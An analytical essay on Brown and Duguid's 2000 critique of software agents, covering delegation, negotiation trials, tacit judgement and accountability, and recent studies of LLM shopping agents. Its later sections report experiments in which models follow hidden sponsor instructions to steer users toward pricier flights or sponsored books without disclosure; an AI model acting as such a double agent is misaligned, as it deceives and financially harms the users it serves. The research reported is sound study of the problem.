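# Paul Duguid and John Seely Brown's critique of software agents in "Agents and Angels" (2000)

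## What software agents were expected to do in the late 1990s

*Agents and Angels* is the second chapter of *The Social Life of Information*, a book by John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid about what predictions for information technology leave out. Harvard Business School Press published the book in March 2000, and the online journal *First Monday* reprinted the chapter in April. Brown was then chief scientist of Xerox Corporation and director of its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Duguid researched the social and cultural side of education at the University of California, Berkeley. The chapter is about software agents, or bots, which are programs that carry out tasks for a person or organisation without direction at each step. Brown and Duguid wrote that some futurists made agents sound like angels hovering over the user's shoulder. They called themselves "great admirers" of agents and wanted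 to "ground them in social life" rather than dismiss them.

### Agents already at work

Many agents were in daily use by 2000. Search sites such as Yahoo!, Lycos, Excite and Alta Vista ran programs that continuously catalogued the web. Macintosh computers came with Sherlock, which sent one query to several search engines and combined the results. "Shopbots" compared prices on different sellers' websites on request.

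Brown and Duguid used Sherlock to search for "knobot", a name for a kind of network agent. It quickly returned 51 hits. Ten were duplicates, eleven led to a single document that its host computer did not recognize, and fourteen led to one page where the word was more or less irrelevant. They warned against reading much into one crude search, but took it as a reminder that every catalogue of the web is incomplete and out of date.

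Amazon and the music seller CDNow used agents to recommend products through collaborative filtering. MIT News, in *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (1995), described an early version, a music service named HOMR. A new user filled in a survey. The program compared the answers with everyone else's, found the people with the most similar tastes (the user's "nearest neighbors"), and recommended what they liked. It needed no information about the music itself, and its suggestions improved as more people joined. Amazon used its customers' purchases and preferences in much the same way. One weakness, which Brown and Duguid mention in a footnote, is that a customer who buys presents for other people gets recommendations based on those people's tastes.

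### The case for delegation

Pattie Maes, the most prominent advocate of software agents, led the research on them at the MIT Media Laboratory and helped found Firefly, a company that sold the technology. She made the case for agents in many places, including *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 essay for *Scientific American*. Computers, she wrote, responded only to "direct manipulation", meaning that nothing happened until a person typed, clicked or touched something. She argued that untrained people with limited attention could not run increasingly complex software and networks that way. They would have to delegate tasks to agents and let the agents make some of the decisions about how to do them.

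Maes used an e-mail program to explain three ways of building an agent. A user can write a rule that forwards every message containing the word "meeting" to an assistant, but then the agent is only as good as the user's programming. Engineers can instead try to give the program facts about offices and assistants, from which it infers that it should forward the message. Forty years of such work had produced no commercial agent. Maes's group preferred programs that watched the user, noticed that these messages always went to the assistant, and offered to forward them automatically. If such agents succeeded, almost anyone would have the kind of support staff that only a privileged few could afford at the time.

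In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet, Maes argued that people could not manage the complexity of the online world unaided, or soon would not be able to, and that better interfaces would not solve the problem. She said that agents would always make mistakes, but that anyone who delegates, to a person or a program, gives up some accuracy, and people do it because they lack the time to do everything themselves. She expected users to accept agents gradually. Trust, according to another extract at Elon University, "has to be earned, and that always takes time."

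This argument is strong because it compares agents with human assistants rather than with perfection, so a list of an agent's errors does not refute it. Brown and Duguid challenged the comparison, arguing that software lacks the judgement human assistants use to fill gaps in instructions.

### Agents that buy and sell

Maes's group took delegation furthest in shopping. Maes, Robert Guttman and Alexandros Moukas identified three stages of buying that agents could handle. Product brokering helps a buyer decide what to buy, merchant brokering helps decide whom to buy it from, and negotiation settles the price and other terms. Brown and Duguid organised their discussion of shopping agents around the same stages. Amazon's recommendations were a form of product brokering, and shopbots did merchant brokering.

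One of the first shopbots, BargainFinder, looked up the price of a CD at several online shops. A third of the shops blocked all of its requests, as Moukas, Guttman and Maes reported in *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce* (1998). The shops did not want to compete on price alone, and BargainFinder ignored everything else they offered. A later shopbot, Jango, got round the blocks by sending each request from the customer's own browser, so that it looked like a visit from a person. Moukas and colleagues concluded that merchants with a website will have to deal with agents whether they like it or not. The group's next system, Tête-à-Tête, was meant to let the agents of buyers and sellers negotiate over many features besides price. Two years later, Brown and Duguid worried that quality and service drop out of the market where bots compare only prices. Advocates of agents had already noticed this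 problem and thought that better agents could solve it.

Negotiation was the most ambitious stage, and the MIT group tested it with people. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes a six-hour trial of a system called Kasbah at a Media Laboratory symposium on 30 October 1996. The paper reports about 200 participants in its summary and 171 in its results. Each participant received three objects and 50 "bits" of play money. The money had some value because a bottle of wine cost 70 bits at the end of the day.

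To create an agent, a user chose whether it should buy or sell, picked one of nine goods, and set a starting price, a limit and a strategy. Every agent had until five o'clock. The strategy determined how the agent's price moved from the starting point to the limit. An "anxious" seller came down in a straight line. A "greedy" seller held out and dropped its price late, along a cubic curve, and a "cool-headed" one followed a quadratic curve between the two. A formula that fits this description is

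p(t) = s − (s − m)(t/T)^k

where s is the starting price, m the lowest acceptable price, t the time that has passed and T the time allowed. The exponent k is 1 for anxious, 2 for cool-headed and 3 for greedy. Halfway through its time, a seller that started at 60 bits with a minimum of 30 would ask 45 if anxious, 52.5 if cool-headed and about 56 if greedy.

The agents bargained in turns, and the marketplace program gave each agent one turn before any got a second. On its turn, a selling agent found the buying agent with the highest current bid and requested its price. It then made an offer at that bid, or at its own asking price if that was higher. The buying agent could reply only yes or no, and a yes was binding. After a yes, the system paged both owners, who went to a transaction centre to exchange the goods.

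Participants created 625 agents, of which 510 made deals. Anxious buyers generally paid more than "frugal" buyers, the counterpart of greedy sellers. A mug cost anxious buyers about 45 bits and frugal buyers about 25. Surprisingly, frugal agents had the highest success rate for most goods, although among agents buying mugs, 90 per cent of the anxious ones made a deal and only 65 per cent of the frugal ones did. Chavez and colleagues suspected that people were bargaining by hand, since users changed or deleted agents 6.5 times on average. When somebody spread a false rumour that everyone would receive a free watch, the price of watches fell sharply as owners hurried to change their agents' prices. Some people bought more than they could pay for, partly because their agents shared no budget. Others skipped sessions of the symposium to follow their agents' every move, although the technology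 was meant to save time.

Chavez and colleagues stressed trust most. Early tests had suggested that people were uncomfortable letting an agent make a purchase when its behaviour was complex and hard to predict, so the group simplified the agents. They concluded that users' trust, more than the state of artificial intelligence, limited how sophisticated a trading agent could be.

More than three years after that trial, Brown and Duguid wrote that "true negotiating bots do not yet exist". Taken literally, this was wrong, because Kasbah's agents had made binding offers on people's behalf and closed deals. But each agent only moved a single number along a curve that its owner had chosen. The owners themselves reacted to news and changed their minds about what they wanted and what they would pay. The organisers had also removed one of the main risks of dealing with strangers by having the transaction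 centre complete the exchange when the other party was late or did not turn up. Brown and Duguid used "negotiation" to mean a process in which people revise their goals as they go and look after the relationship as well as the price, so Kasbah is weak evidence against them.

### The bolder forecasts

Other people expected far more of agents than Kasbah offered. The most precise forecast Brown and Duguid cited, from a 1997 article in a marketing journal, was that by 2005 at least a quarter of PC and workstation users would let personal agents anticipate their needs. Björn Hermans, in *Intelligent Software Agents on the Internet*, credited an almost identical prediction to a 1995 report by Peter Janca, who had consulted a panel. In Janca's version, the agents would also find and buy products. But Hermans noted that some panel members were sure people would never let an agent buy goods for them.

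Researchers at IBM anticipated "billions of intelligent agents" that would handle negotiations of any complexity, though Brown and Duguid noted that IBM had since abandoned the work. Bill Gates predicted that bots would soon develop personality. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT wrote in *Being Digital* (1995), "Agents will dispatch agents." Brown and Duguid found much reasonable forecasting in such predictions, but also a good deal of "technological evangelism."

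Some researchers in the field also had doubts. In *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* (1999), Hyacinth Nwana and Divine Ndumu of British Telecommunications reviewed five years of promises. They imagined a personal agent that arranges a traveller's trip from England to the American East Coast by negotiating with the agents of airlines, hotels and car-hire firms. To do that, the programs must find one another, share a language and use terms such as "first leg" in the same sense. They thought that researchers had largely sidelined the problem of shared meanings, and they knew of hardly any such systems in use. Maes had originally proposed a personal assistant that watches the user and suggests better ways of working. Nwana and Ndumu wrote that this idea had "been quietly dropped" for a weaker one, in which a program uses a profile of the user to recommend films or books. Prototypes had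 shown that the weaker idea worked.

### Shneiderman's objection and Maes's reply

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought designers should give users better controls instead of agents. He had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces with rapid, reversible actions, selection by pointing, and immediate feedback. He and Maes debated the question at two conferences in early 1997, and the magazine *interactions* printed excerpts under the title *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

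Shneiderman demonstrated displays that put thousands of items on the screen at once. One showed 4,700 young offenders as points, arranged by age and by the number of days until a decision on their treatment. Some unexpected lines looked like a bug but turned out to be people brought in on the same day, in the same county, on the same drug charge. He argued that the eye picks up such a pattern in a tenth of a second, and that it is hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate it.

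His main concern, though, was responsibility. People who can see and control what a system does can take responsibility for the result. He said that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents "undermines human responsibility" because it presents the computer as the active party when a programmer or an operator caused the failure.

Maes replied that agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it. Shneiderman's examples involved professional users and well-organised data, whereas her own users might spend a couple of hours a week on the web, which was too disorderly to display in the same way. She added that people do not want to do some tasks themselves, however good the interface is. Even if her car's engine had a perfect interface, she would take it to a mechanic, give up control over the details and be content with a more or less satisfactory job. She accepted that users must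 understand what an agent does and must never feel out of control. Asked about cockpits and medical systems, she said that she had worked on problems where an error, such as an unwanted web page, does little harm.

By the end of the debate, Shneiderman and Maes were closer than its title suggests. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", that adaptive programs could be useful below the surface as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. He also welcomed "the new Pattie", contrasting her with an earlier one who had predicted that agents would appear on the screen as living entities with facial expressions. Maes answered that he was quoting separate work on animated characters, but nearly the same sentence appears in *Intelligent Software*, where the subject is software agents.

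An accident during one of the debates illustrated Shneiderman's point about responsibility. Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using it to photograph the event, and almost all the pictures came out blurred. He had not known to place the focus point on the speakers, and it had fallen on a poster behind them. Shneiderman took part of the blame for failing to instruct Wexelblat. He thought Wexelblat might share the blame as the user, and so might the manufacturer, for a design that gave no proper feedback.

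In her 1995 essay, Maes left open whether users should be responsible for what their agents do. In 1997 she said they should, since an agent is software that runs on the user's behalf. She did not see why the problem was specific to agents rather than software in general.

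## The argument that software lacks the judgement delegation requires

Maes defended agents by comparing them with human assistants, who also make mistakes. Brown and Duguid thought the comparison left out most of what an assistant does. They argued that nobody can give complete instructions for any but the simplest task, so a human assistant fills the gaps with judgement, which nobody can write down as rules. People acquire that judgement by living and working with others. Brown and Duguid concluded that software cannot fill the gaps because it has no such life.

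### Programs described as people, and people as programs

Brown and Duguid first argued that giving software names such as Sherlock and Jeeves, and job titles such as "personal assistant", suggests that a program and a person could do the same job. Other writers described people in terms that suit software. One definition classed humans, other animals, mobile robots and software agents together as "goal pursuing agents". On that description, choosing, negotiating and developing a taste are all information processing by an individual, and a program might do them as well as a brain. Brown and Duguid objected that these activities are social, and that the description leaves out the social part before anyone has asked whether software can manage it.

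The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a related criticism in *Agencies at the Interface* (2006), where she treated software agents as the latest form of an old dream of artefacts that know their owners and accompany them.

A misleading description makes software's success hard to interpret, though it does not prove that the software will fail at the task. Kasbah's agents, for example, "negotiated" only in a narrow sense. Brown and Duguid quoted the computer scientist Robert Wilensky, who said that social problems were so hard that "one had to hope that they weren't on the critical path". They replied that plans for personal agents had now put social problems on that path.

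### Goals that change along the way

Calling people goal pursuers means assuming that they know their goals when they start. Brown and Duguid's main evidence against this came from the anthropologist Jean Lave, whose team followed people round supermarkets. The shoppers set out with a list that looked like instructions for a bot, and afterwards they explained their purchases in terms of "best buys" and "lowest prices". In between, according to Brown and Duguid, they continually changed their goals, preferences and rules, and often discovered what they wanted by shopping for it.

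Lave's *Arithmetic Procedures In Everyday Situations* (1982) is an early account of the research, which covered 25 experienced shoppers in Orange County, California. A partial analysis covered 450 items that 13 of them bought. The shoppers had a problem choosing 185 of the items, and used arithmetic to get past it for 79. They calculated late, after narrowing the choice to two or occasionally three products. Lave concluded that shoppers mostly used arithmetic to justify a choice just before or after making it.

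One woman put her usual two-pound packet of noodles, at $1.12, into her cart and remarked that it was cheaper than another brand, whose four-pound bag cost $1.98. To show this, she rounded the prices to $1 for two pounds and $2 for four, and found no difference. She had wanted to find one, so she started again with more exact figures. Those figures favour the larger bag, at 49.5 cents a pound against 56. A shopbot programmed to find the lowest price per pound would therefore have bought the larger bag, even though she had said that a bag of that size would probably take her six months to use.

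This supports the claim that people's accounts of their shopping differ from what they do. The 1982 figures give less support to the word "continually", because the other 265 items went into the cart without a snag. A program could presumably have reordered most of them from a list.

Brown and Duguid also pointed to negotiations that people hardly notice. In a conversation, people settle who speaks next with a glance, a pause or a change of posture. Strangers on a crowded pavement get past one another without speaking or following a rule such as "keep left". They notice the negotiation only when it fails and two people step the same way, then both step back. A quarrelsome committee needs explicit rules about who may speak and for how long, because the informal process has broken down. Brown and Duguid thought developers who talked of negotiating bots had in mind something like the committee's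 formal negotiation.

People make exceptions to protect what Brown and Duguid called the social fabric, the trust and relationships that make further dealings possible. Someone who is in the right may drop a demand because pressing it would do too much damage. A stock exchange may suspend its own rules to save the market. Brown and Duguid thought it would be hard for a bot to apply the principle people follow in such cases: "if following the rules causes damage, then abandon the rules".

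### Sympathetic disobedience

IBM's researchers had explained agents by comparing them to an assistant told, "When x happens, do y". Brown and Duguid questioned whether human assistants work like that. In their view, delegation depends on "sympathetic disobedience" as much as on obedience. When circumstances change, a good assistant departs from an instruction in order to do what the person who gave it wanted.

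Labour disputes show how heavily work depends on judgement. Workers who "work to rule" do exactly what their contract requires and nothing more. They break no rule, but the work slows or stops because no contract lists everything a job needs.

Brown and Duguid's other example was online share trading, where programs executed orders that a sensible broker would have held back because there were too few buyers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor orders the sale of 10,000 shares quoted at $20 and expects $200,000. Buyers have bid $20 for only 1,000 shares, $18 for another 2,000 and $12 for another 7,000. A human broker would pause and call the client before selling. A program that carries out the order at once collects $20,000, $36,000 and $84,000 from the three groups of shares, so the investor gets $140,000, an average of $14 a share.

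The investor could have given a better order, such as to sell nothing below $18. The program would then have sold 3,000 shares for $56,000 and kept the rest. But if buyers were scarce because of bad news, the price might have dropped to $8 the next day. The other 7,000 shares would then have brought in only $56,000, and the total of $112,000 would have been less than the blind sale raised. Or the investor might have needed $130,000 that afternoon to complete the purchase of a house, in which case the blind sale was right. Each case suggests another clause for the order, and Brown and Duguid argue that nobody can write all the clauses in advance.

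That point is about instructions in general, so it applies as much to a clerk who follows orders to the letter as to a program. Better software could change who or what fills the gaps in the instructions, but the point would still hold.

The phrase "when x happens, do y" also describes only some of the agents of the 1990s. It fits e-mail rules that users write by hand, an approach Maes had considered and rejected in favour of programs that learn by watching the user. Brown and Duguid acknowledged that developers usually claimed more autonomy for their agents, but answered that autonomy raises the different problem of who takes responsibility for an agent's decisions.

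Brown and Duguid's Sherlock search for "knobot" shows that a program can follow an instruction without serving its purpose. Of the 51 hits, only four led to documents of any substance, which were two chapters of a Stanford University report on how agents could make it easier to search the web and digital libraries. None led to the more usual spelling, "knowbot". A librarian would probably have suggested that spelling, but Sherlock searched for the word it was given. The search was crude, but Brown and Duguid used it to ask what would happen if a user requested the "best" or the "most reliable" knobot and left the program to work out what that meant.

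### What rules leave out

Brown and Duguid relied on the political philosopher Michael Oakeshott for their idea of judgement. In a 1967 essay on teaching, Oakeshott defined judgement as the tacit part of knowledge, which is "unspecifiable in propositions" and does not take the form of rules. Most English speakers, for example, use the language's grammar correctly without being able to state it. A teacher can give pupils facts and rules, but Oakeshott thought pupils pick up judgement by taking part in an activity alongside people who already have it. In *The Critique of Scientism*, McIntyre places Oakeshott and the philosopher Gilbert Ryle among the thinkers who have used tacit knowledge to resist the idea that natural science is the model for all knowledge.

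"Unspecifiable" can mean that the list of rules would be too long to write, or that no list would do, however long. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) defends the second, stronger meaning, citing the decades engineers spent on expert systems, programs meant to run on specialists' explicit knowledge. The failure of that effort is compatible with either meaning, since the list may have been too long to finish. Brown and Duguid need only the weaker meaning, because an investor cannot hand over a list that is too long to write.

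Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since tested how well written criteria can capture human judgement. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, they collected 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including mathematics, law, journalism and fiction. The judgements were real decisions, such as whether a journal or conference accepted a paper or how many readers voted for a story. The researchers compared two ways of predicting these judgements. In the first, language models proposed criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud" for a story, and scored every text against them, while simple programs checked any criteria that code could check. In the second, the researchers trained a language model directly on the texts and decisions, letting it find its own patterns.

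The trained model predicted better than the written criteria in all seven fields. For votes in one Reddit forum, the written criteria picked the more popular of two stories about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Spangher and colleagues estimated that finding every remaining criterion would add less than half a percentage point. The trained model scored 79 per cent, or about 73 after the researchers corrected for misleading cues. Written criteria captured at least 85 per cent of what the trained model could predict in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61 to 85 per cent in humour, fiction and peer review.

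The gap also tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement. This fits the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of "collective tacit knowledge", which a group holds jointly and its members absorb by belonging to it. Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gap, including badly worded criteria and weak models, but they do not claim to have proved that tacit knowledge causes it. Their results are good evidence for Oakeshott's view that rules leave something out, although in several fields the rules leave out less than a reader of Oakeshott might expect.

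### Whether software can learn judgement

Brown and Duguid wrote that judgement and discretion "are not features of software" but products of "human socialization and experience". They wrote that bots "live a wretchedly impoverished social existence", and cited the computer scientist Mark Humphrys, who argued that even a bot that could learn as people do would lack the rich stimuli from which people develop judgement.

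This is the weakest part of the argument. People acquire judgement through social life, but it does not follow that this is the only way to acquire it. Social life also leaves an enormous record in what people write and in which texts, products and answers they prefer. A program that learns from this record does not need anyone to state the rules. In 2000 there was little reason to expect such a program to learn much, and Brown and Duguid did not discuss the possibility.

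In the experiment on human preferences, the model that beat the written criteria was itself a fairly small piece of software. Without taking part in a writers' group or prize jury, it learned from examples something about their choices that the criteria missed. If judgement is the part of knowledge that rules leave out, then software can have some of it, and Brown and Duguid's flat statement is false. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* agrees that tacit knowledge cannot take the form of rules, and holds that the valuable abilities of language models lie in exactly this kind of knowledge.

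Philosophers have also considered this question. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes Budding's argument that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal state accounts for all the behaviour that the rule covers. Davies denied that neural networks meet this definition. Even if Budding is right that language models do, the definition includes nothing about social life, so a system could satisfy it and still lack the kind of judgement that Brown and Duguid had in mind.

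Collins gives the best reply on Duguid and Brown's behalf. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he grants that language models have made startling progress with language and might keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. But he objects that they have "no moral compass" and produce fabrications as fluently as facts. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and Thorne compare how these models gather data with how scientists build knowledge. They argue that expert judgement rests on conversations within small groups of specialists that the models cannot access. The published record contains what specialists chose to print, and much less about whom they trust or which results they quietly ignore. A broker's judgement could similarly rest on unrecorded conversations with colleagues about which clients mean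 what they say.

Collins's own career complicates the reply. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) recounts how he immersed himself in the community of gravitational-wave physicists from the mid-1990s. By the end of the decade he could join in their technical conversations without being a physicist, an ability he called "interactional expertise". This suggests that a person can learn a good deal of a field's judgement through language, without doing the work. But Collins learned it over years spent among people who could respond to him. *Expertise revisited I* also casts doubt on whether talk is enough, and proposes that researchers should presume that physical immersion in a practice is necessary until someone shows otherwise.

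Another experiment seems at first to support Collins. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether one language model could convey a concept to another. The first model labelled texts according to the concept, for instance whether a joke ends with a surprise. The second saw the labelled texts and wrote an instruction meant to reproduce the labels, and the researchers tested that instruction on new texts. Of 1,270 concepts, 321 already met the researchers' standard, 884 were conveyed better as the models became more capable, and 65 levelled off below the standard. Those 65 concerned identity and social groups, such as a community's in-jokes, more often than the rest did. GPT-5.6, far more capable than the models in the main test, did not bring any of the 65 up to the standard. Yet people often agree about such things. Of the 37 concepts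 in this group for which the researchers found studies of human agreement, 76 per cent showed moderate to high agreement.

However, the test required models to put a concept into words, and Oakeshott's point was that people with judgement cannot do this either. The human studies measured whether people apply a label in the same way, which is easier than working out somebody else's rule. The models labelled the 65 concepts as consistently as they labelled the others. Spangher and colleagues tried giving the models examples as well as definitions, which barely helped, and they suspect that the models lack the knowledge altogether. They may be right, but the models' failure to explain a concept is weak evidence that they don't understand it.

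A narrower version of Brown and Duguid's claim survives. Some judgement depends on conversation and membership in a community and is rarely written down, so a program that learns from written records will probably lack it. How much this matters depends on the task. Predicting which story readers will like is also very different from knowing when to disobey a client, so evidence about software's ability to do the first does not settle whether it can do the second.

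### Complementarity

Brown and Duguid concluded that people and bots work in different, though overlapping, spheres, and that designers should generally pursue "not substitution but complementarity". They thought software should do what people do badly, such as searching and sorting large amounts of data, and leave people the tasks that call for judgement. For example, they wanted cash machines to supply money but leave the spending to people.

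Duguid and Brown left open the possibility that software could take on social tasks. The difficulties they described were "not insurmountable roadblocks", but could cause trouble for researchers who failed to look out for them. In their view, better bots would require a better understanding of how people negotiate. This is more cautious than the statement that judgement is not a feature of software, and it has held up better. Complementarity is hard to use as a guide because it depends on a list of what software does badly, and that list changes. A designer who had divided work between people and software on this basis in 2000 would have had to keep revising the division.

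### The replies to Bill Joy

Brown and Duguid soon used the argument for a different purpose. In April 2000 Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that copy themselves and escape human control. He feared that once an intelligent robot existed, a robot species that could replace humanity would be only a small step away.

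Brown and Duguid (2000) answered Joy within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They repeated that bots are inept at tasks that call for "judgment, discretion, initiative or tacit understanding", and are therefore "complementary systems, not rivals to humanity". They wrote that robots' greatest handicap was their lack of a social existence, because social life shapes how people speak, learn, think and develop common sense. In their view, artificial life would remain more a metaphor for society than a threat to it until it could do the things that people do together, such as singing in a choir, getting through a committee meeting, joining unions and passing laws.

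The list is partly a joke, but it has an argument behind it. Societies deal with danger by acting together, as they do against epidemics, so something that cannot organise itself would be at a disadvantage against people who can. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer reply, extended the list to include designing a lab and reaching an agreement. It also required artificial life to manage these things "among themselves", which is a more demanding standard because a program that merely joins a debate between people would no longer meet it.

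Brown and Duguid argued in the chapter that bots made poor assistants because they lacked a social life. In their replies, they drew the much bigger conclusion that this lack made robots harmless. But a machine might do a great deal of damage without a social life. They partly recognised this and discussed mindless replication separately, using the example of a seaweed that had spread across the sea floor off France and California. They argued that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, which people can change, and that artificial replicators in particular worked only under carefully controlled conditions.

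They also relied on forecasts that have not held up. Both replies describe robots as unable to learn "in any significant way" and computer science as about as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence or common sense of a five-year-old. Language models have since made the claim about language out of date, as even Collins accepts. The 2001 reply also mentions a poll at a robotics conference, Humanoids 2000, where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" at zero on a scale from zero to five. The poll is better evidence of expert opinion in 2000 than of robots' prospects.

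Joy had suggested that scientists of good conscience might refuse to work on dangerous technologies. Brown and Duguid thought individual refusal was too weak, and that institutions were society's real restraint on technology. They pointed to the agencies governments created to deal with nuclear power, and called for people to put as much energy into inventing new institutions as they had into the technology.

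## Whom an agent serves and who answers for what it does

An agent with good judgement can still use it to benefit someone other than its owner. Brown and Duguid's second argument concerns this danger and who answers for an agent when its owner cannot follow what it does.

### Double agents

Amazon recommended books much as the staff of a corner shop might, and customers came to rely on its advice. Then they learned that publishers had paid for some of the endorsements. Amazon said it would always mark the paid ones, but Brown and Duguid thought the loss of trust was irreversible. Customers now had to deal with a "double agent", which appears to serve them while serving someone else.

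An older example was SABRE (spelled "SAABRE" in the chapter), the reservation system of American Airlines. It appeared to list every available flight, but the airline had weighted the list in favour of its own flights. Robert Crandall, the airline's president, told Congress that this advantage was the competitive reason for building the system. The US Civil Aeronautics Board banned such bias in 1984. Brown and Duguid asked whether people who use agents would also need outside agencies to ensure fair play.

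Amazon also had a bot that searched for out-of-print books, with a promise to recommend the cheapest copy. Some customers complained that it often recommended a more expensive one. Brown and Duguid asked whether customers could tell if this was "an inept or a corrupt agent." The recommendation would look the same whether it came from an out-of-date index or a deal with a seller. To find out which, customers would have to redo the search that the bot was supposed to save them.

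### Inept and corrupt shopping assistants

Experiments have found both faults in AI agents, the present-day software agents that run on large language models. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, gave three models a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows. They varied positions, prices, ratings and labels at random and recorded what each model bought. They then estimated a score U for every product, which adds up the effects of its price, position and other features. The probability of choosing product j is

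P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

where the sum runs over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to the score. Of two otherwise identical products, it was therefore about 3.4 times (e^1.224) as likely to choose the one in the top row. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the left-hand column. Telling a model to ignore position made little difference. Nobody had paid for these preferences, and the models were in fact less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag.

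Those models had no instructions from a sponsor, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that did in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, using a setting close to SABRE. A travel company's standing instructions, which the customer never saw, encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but did not require it to. The model then recommended one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. This encouragement was enough to turn 18 of 23 models into double agents that recommended the dearer flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. Newer models have since replaced these, and the rates vary too much to predict how another model would behave.

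People rarely notice when an AI assistant steers them towards sponsored products. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. On an ordinary search page that listed sponsored titles first, 22.4 per cent of readers chose one. With an AI assistant told to persuade them, 61.2 per cent did, and fewer than a quarter of that group reported any bias. When a warning and a "Sponsored" label were added, the share was 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. However, readers in every group were about equally willing to keep their book rather than take a dollar instead, so the persuasion may not have left them worse off. The harm is clearer when a traveller pays double for an equivalent flight.

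A customer who sees one recommendation cannot tell whether the agent is inept or corrupt. Researchers can find out by assigning sponsors at random and repeating the purchase hundreds of times, which supports Brown and Duguid's suggestion that users would depend on outside agencies. Alert users also have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models, except where the sponsored product was harmful.

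Brown and Duguid also wondered whether the person "feeding it information" might control an agent. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for advertisements on 101,363 open servers that supply AI agents with information and services, and found evidence of them on only 0.57 per cent. But only 9.3 per cent of the 6,499 advertisements they collected carried an explicit sponsored label, and the user sees a label only if the agent's model passes it on. They propose a standard label that the user's own software would display whatever the model writes. The experiment with e-books suggests that such a label would do more to inform users than to protect them.

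### Bots that deceive strangers

In July 1998 Duguid advertised a car in Yahoo!'s classified section. Within a day he received a friendly, misspelt e-mail from "Dan", who said that his own car had attracted many inquiries through another website. Duguid tried to thank him and found the address was false. The message had come through a Czech service that conceals senders' identities. "Dan" was no doubt a program that sent the same recommendation to other people selling cars.

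After two lawyers used a bot to advertise immigration services in 6,000 newsgroups, the internet's discussion boards, angry users responded with cancelbots, programs meant to delete messages posted indiscriminately to many groups. One night in September 1996, a rogue cancelbot deleted 30,000 genuine messages. The people who lost them had no dealings with the bot's owner. Even an agent that serves its owner faithfully can harm other people, so loyalty to the user is not enough to make an agent safe to release.

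### Autonomy without accountability

A bot that only obeys will fail when a task calls for "sympathetic disobedience", but the owner of a bot that makes its own decisions may not know what it decided, let alone why. Brown and Duguid argued that owners can take responsibility for a bot only if they have some control over it and some insight into it, and most users had little of either. Bots would therefore end up with "autonomy without accountability", and their owners might have "accountability without control".

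Brown and Duguid compared this problem to the failures of Barings Bank, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital and Orange County, where investors had not understood what their traders were doing. Nick Leeson, the trader whose hidden losses ruined Barings, went to prison, but a bot has no liberty or savings to lose. The threat of punishment therefore cannot restrain it in the same way, and the victims must look for a person behind it.

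Finding who is responsible is harder when bots deal with one another. Brown and Duguid gave the example of someone who calls technical support because programs from different companies, such as an operating system and a word processor, do not work together. Each company's support staff disown the problem, because there are too many possible combinations of programs for anyone to know them all. Ten programs can form 45 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500. Brown and Duguid thought it would be impossible to work out how a group of bots had reached a particular state if there were billions of agents, as IBM's researchers anticipated.

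Brown and Duguid argued against relying on stronger encryption to defeat dishonest bots, as technologists often hoped to do. Attackers can use the same computing power, they wrote, and encryption secures only one part of a transaction. DigiCash sold very well encrypted electronic money, but it filed for bankruptcy in November 1998. A digital signature can prove that someone used a particular key, but an organisation still has to check who holds the key and cancel it if it is stolen.

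Duguid and Brown used the cash machine as an example of trust that rests on institutions. Few people can judge whether the machine is reliable, but they deposit their pay in it because they trust the bank and the institutions that regulate the bank. On this view, a user does not need to understand an agent in detail, provided that some organisation does and will answer for it.

### Who can be sued

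Brown and Duguid asked whether anyone could sue Eliza, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, or Shallow Red, a customer-service program, for malpractice. They also asked who should answer for Shallow Red's mistakes, its programmer or the company it represented. The law has since dealt with much of this.

American law had partly settled who answers for a software agent's actions before the chapter appeared. In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted. Under the act, two "electronic agents" can make a binding contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The drafters regarded such a program as a tool and held its user responsible for the results. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program can sometimes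 cancel the transaction if the program offered no chance to correct the error. The act gives no similar right to cancel to someone whose own agent makes a bad bargain. That person must rely on the general law of mistake.

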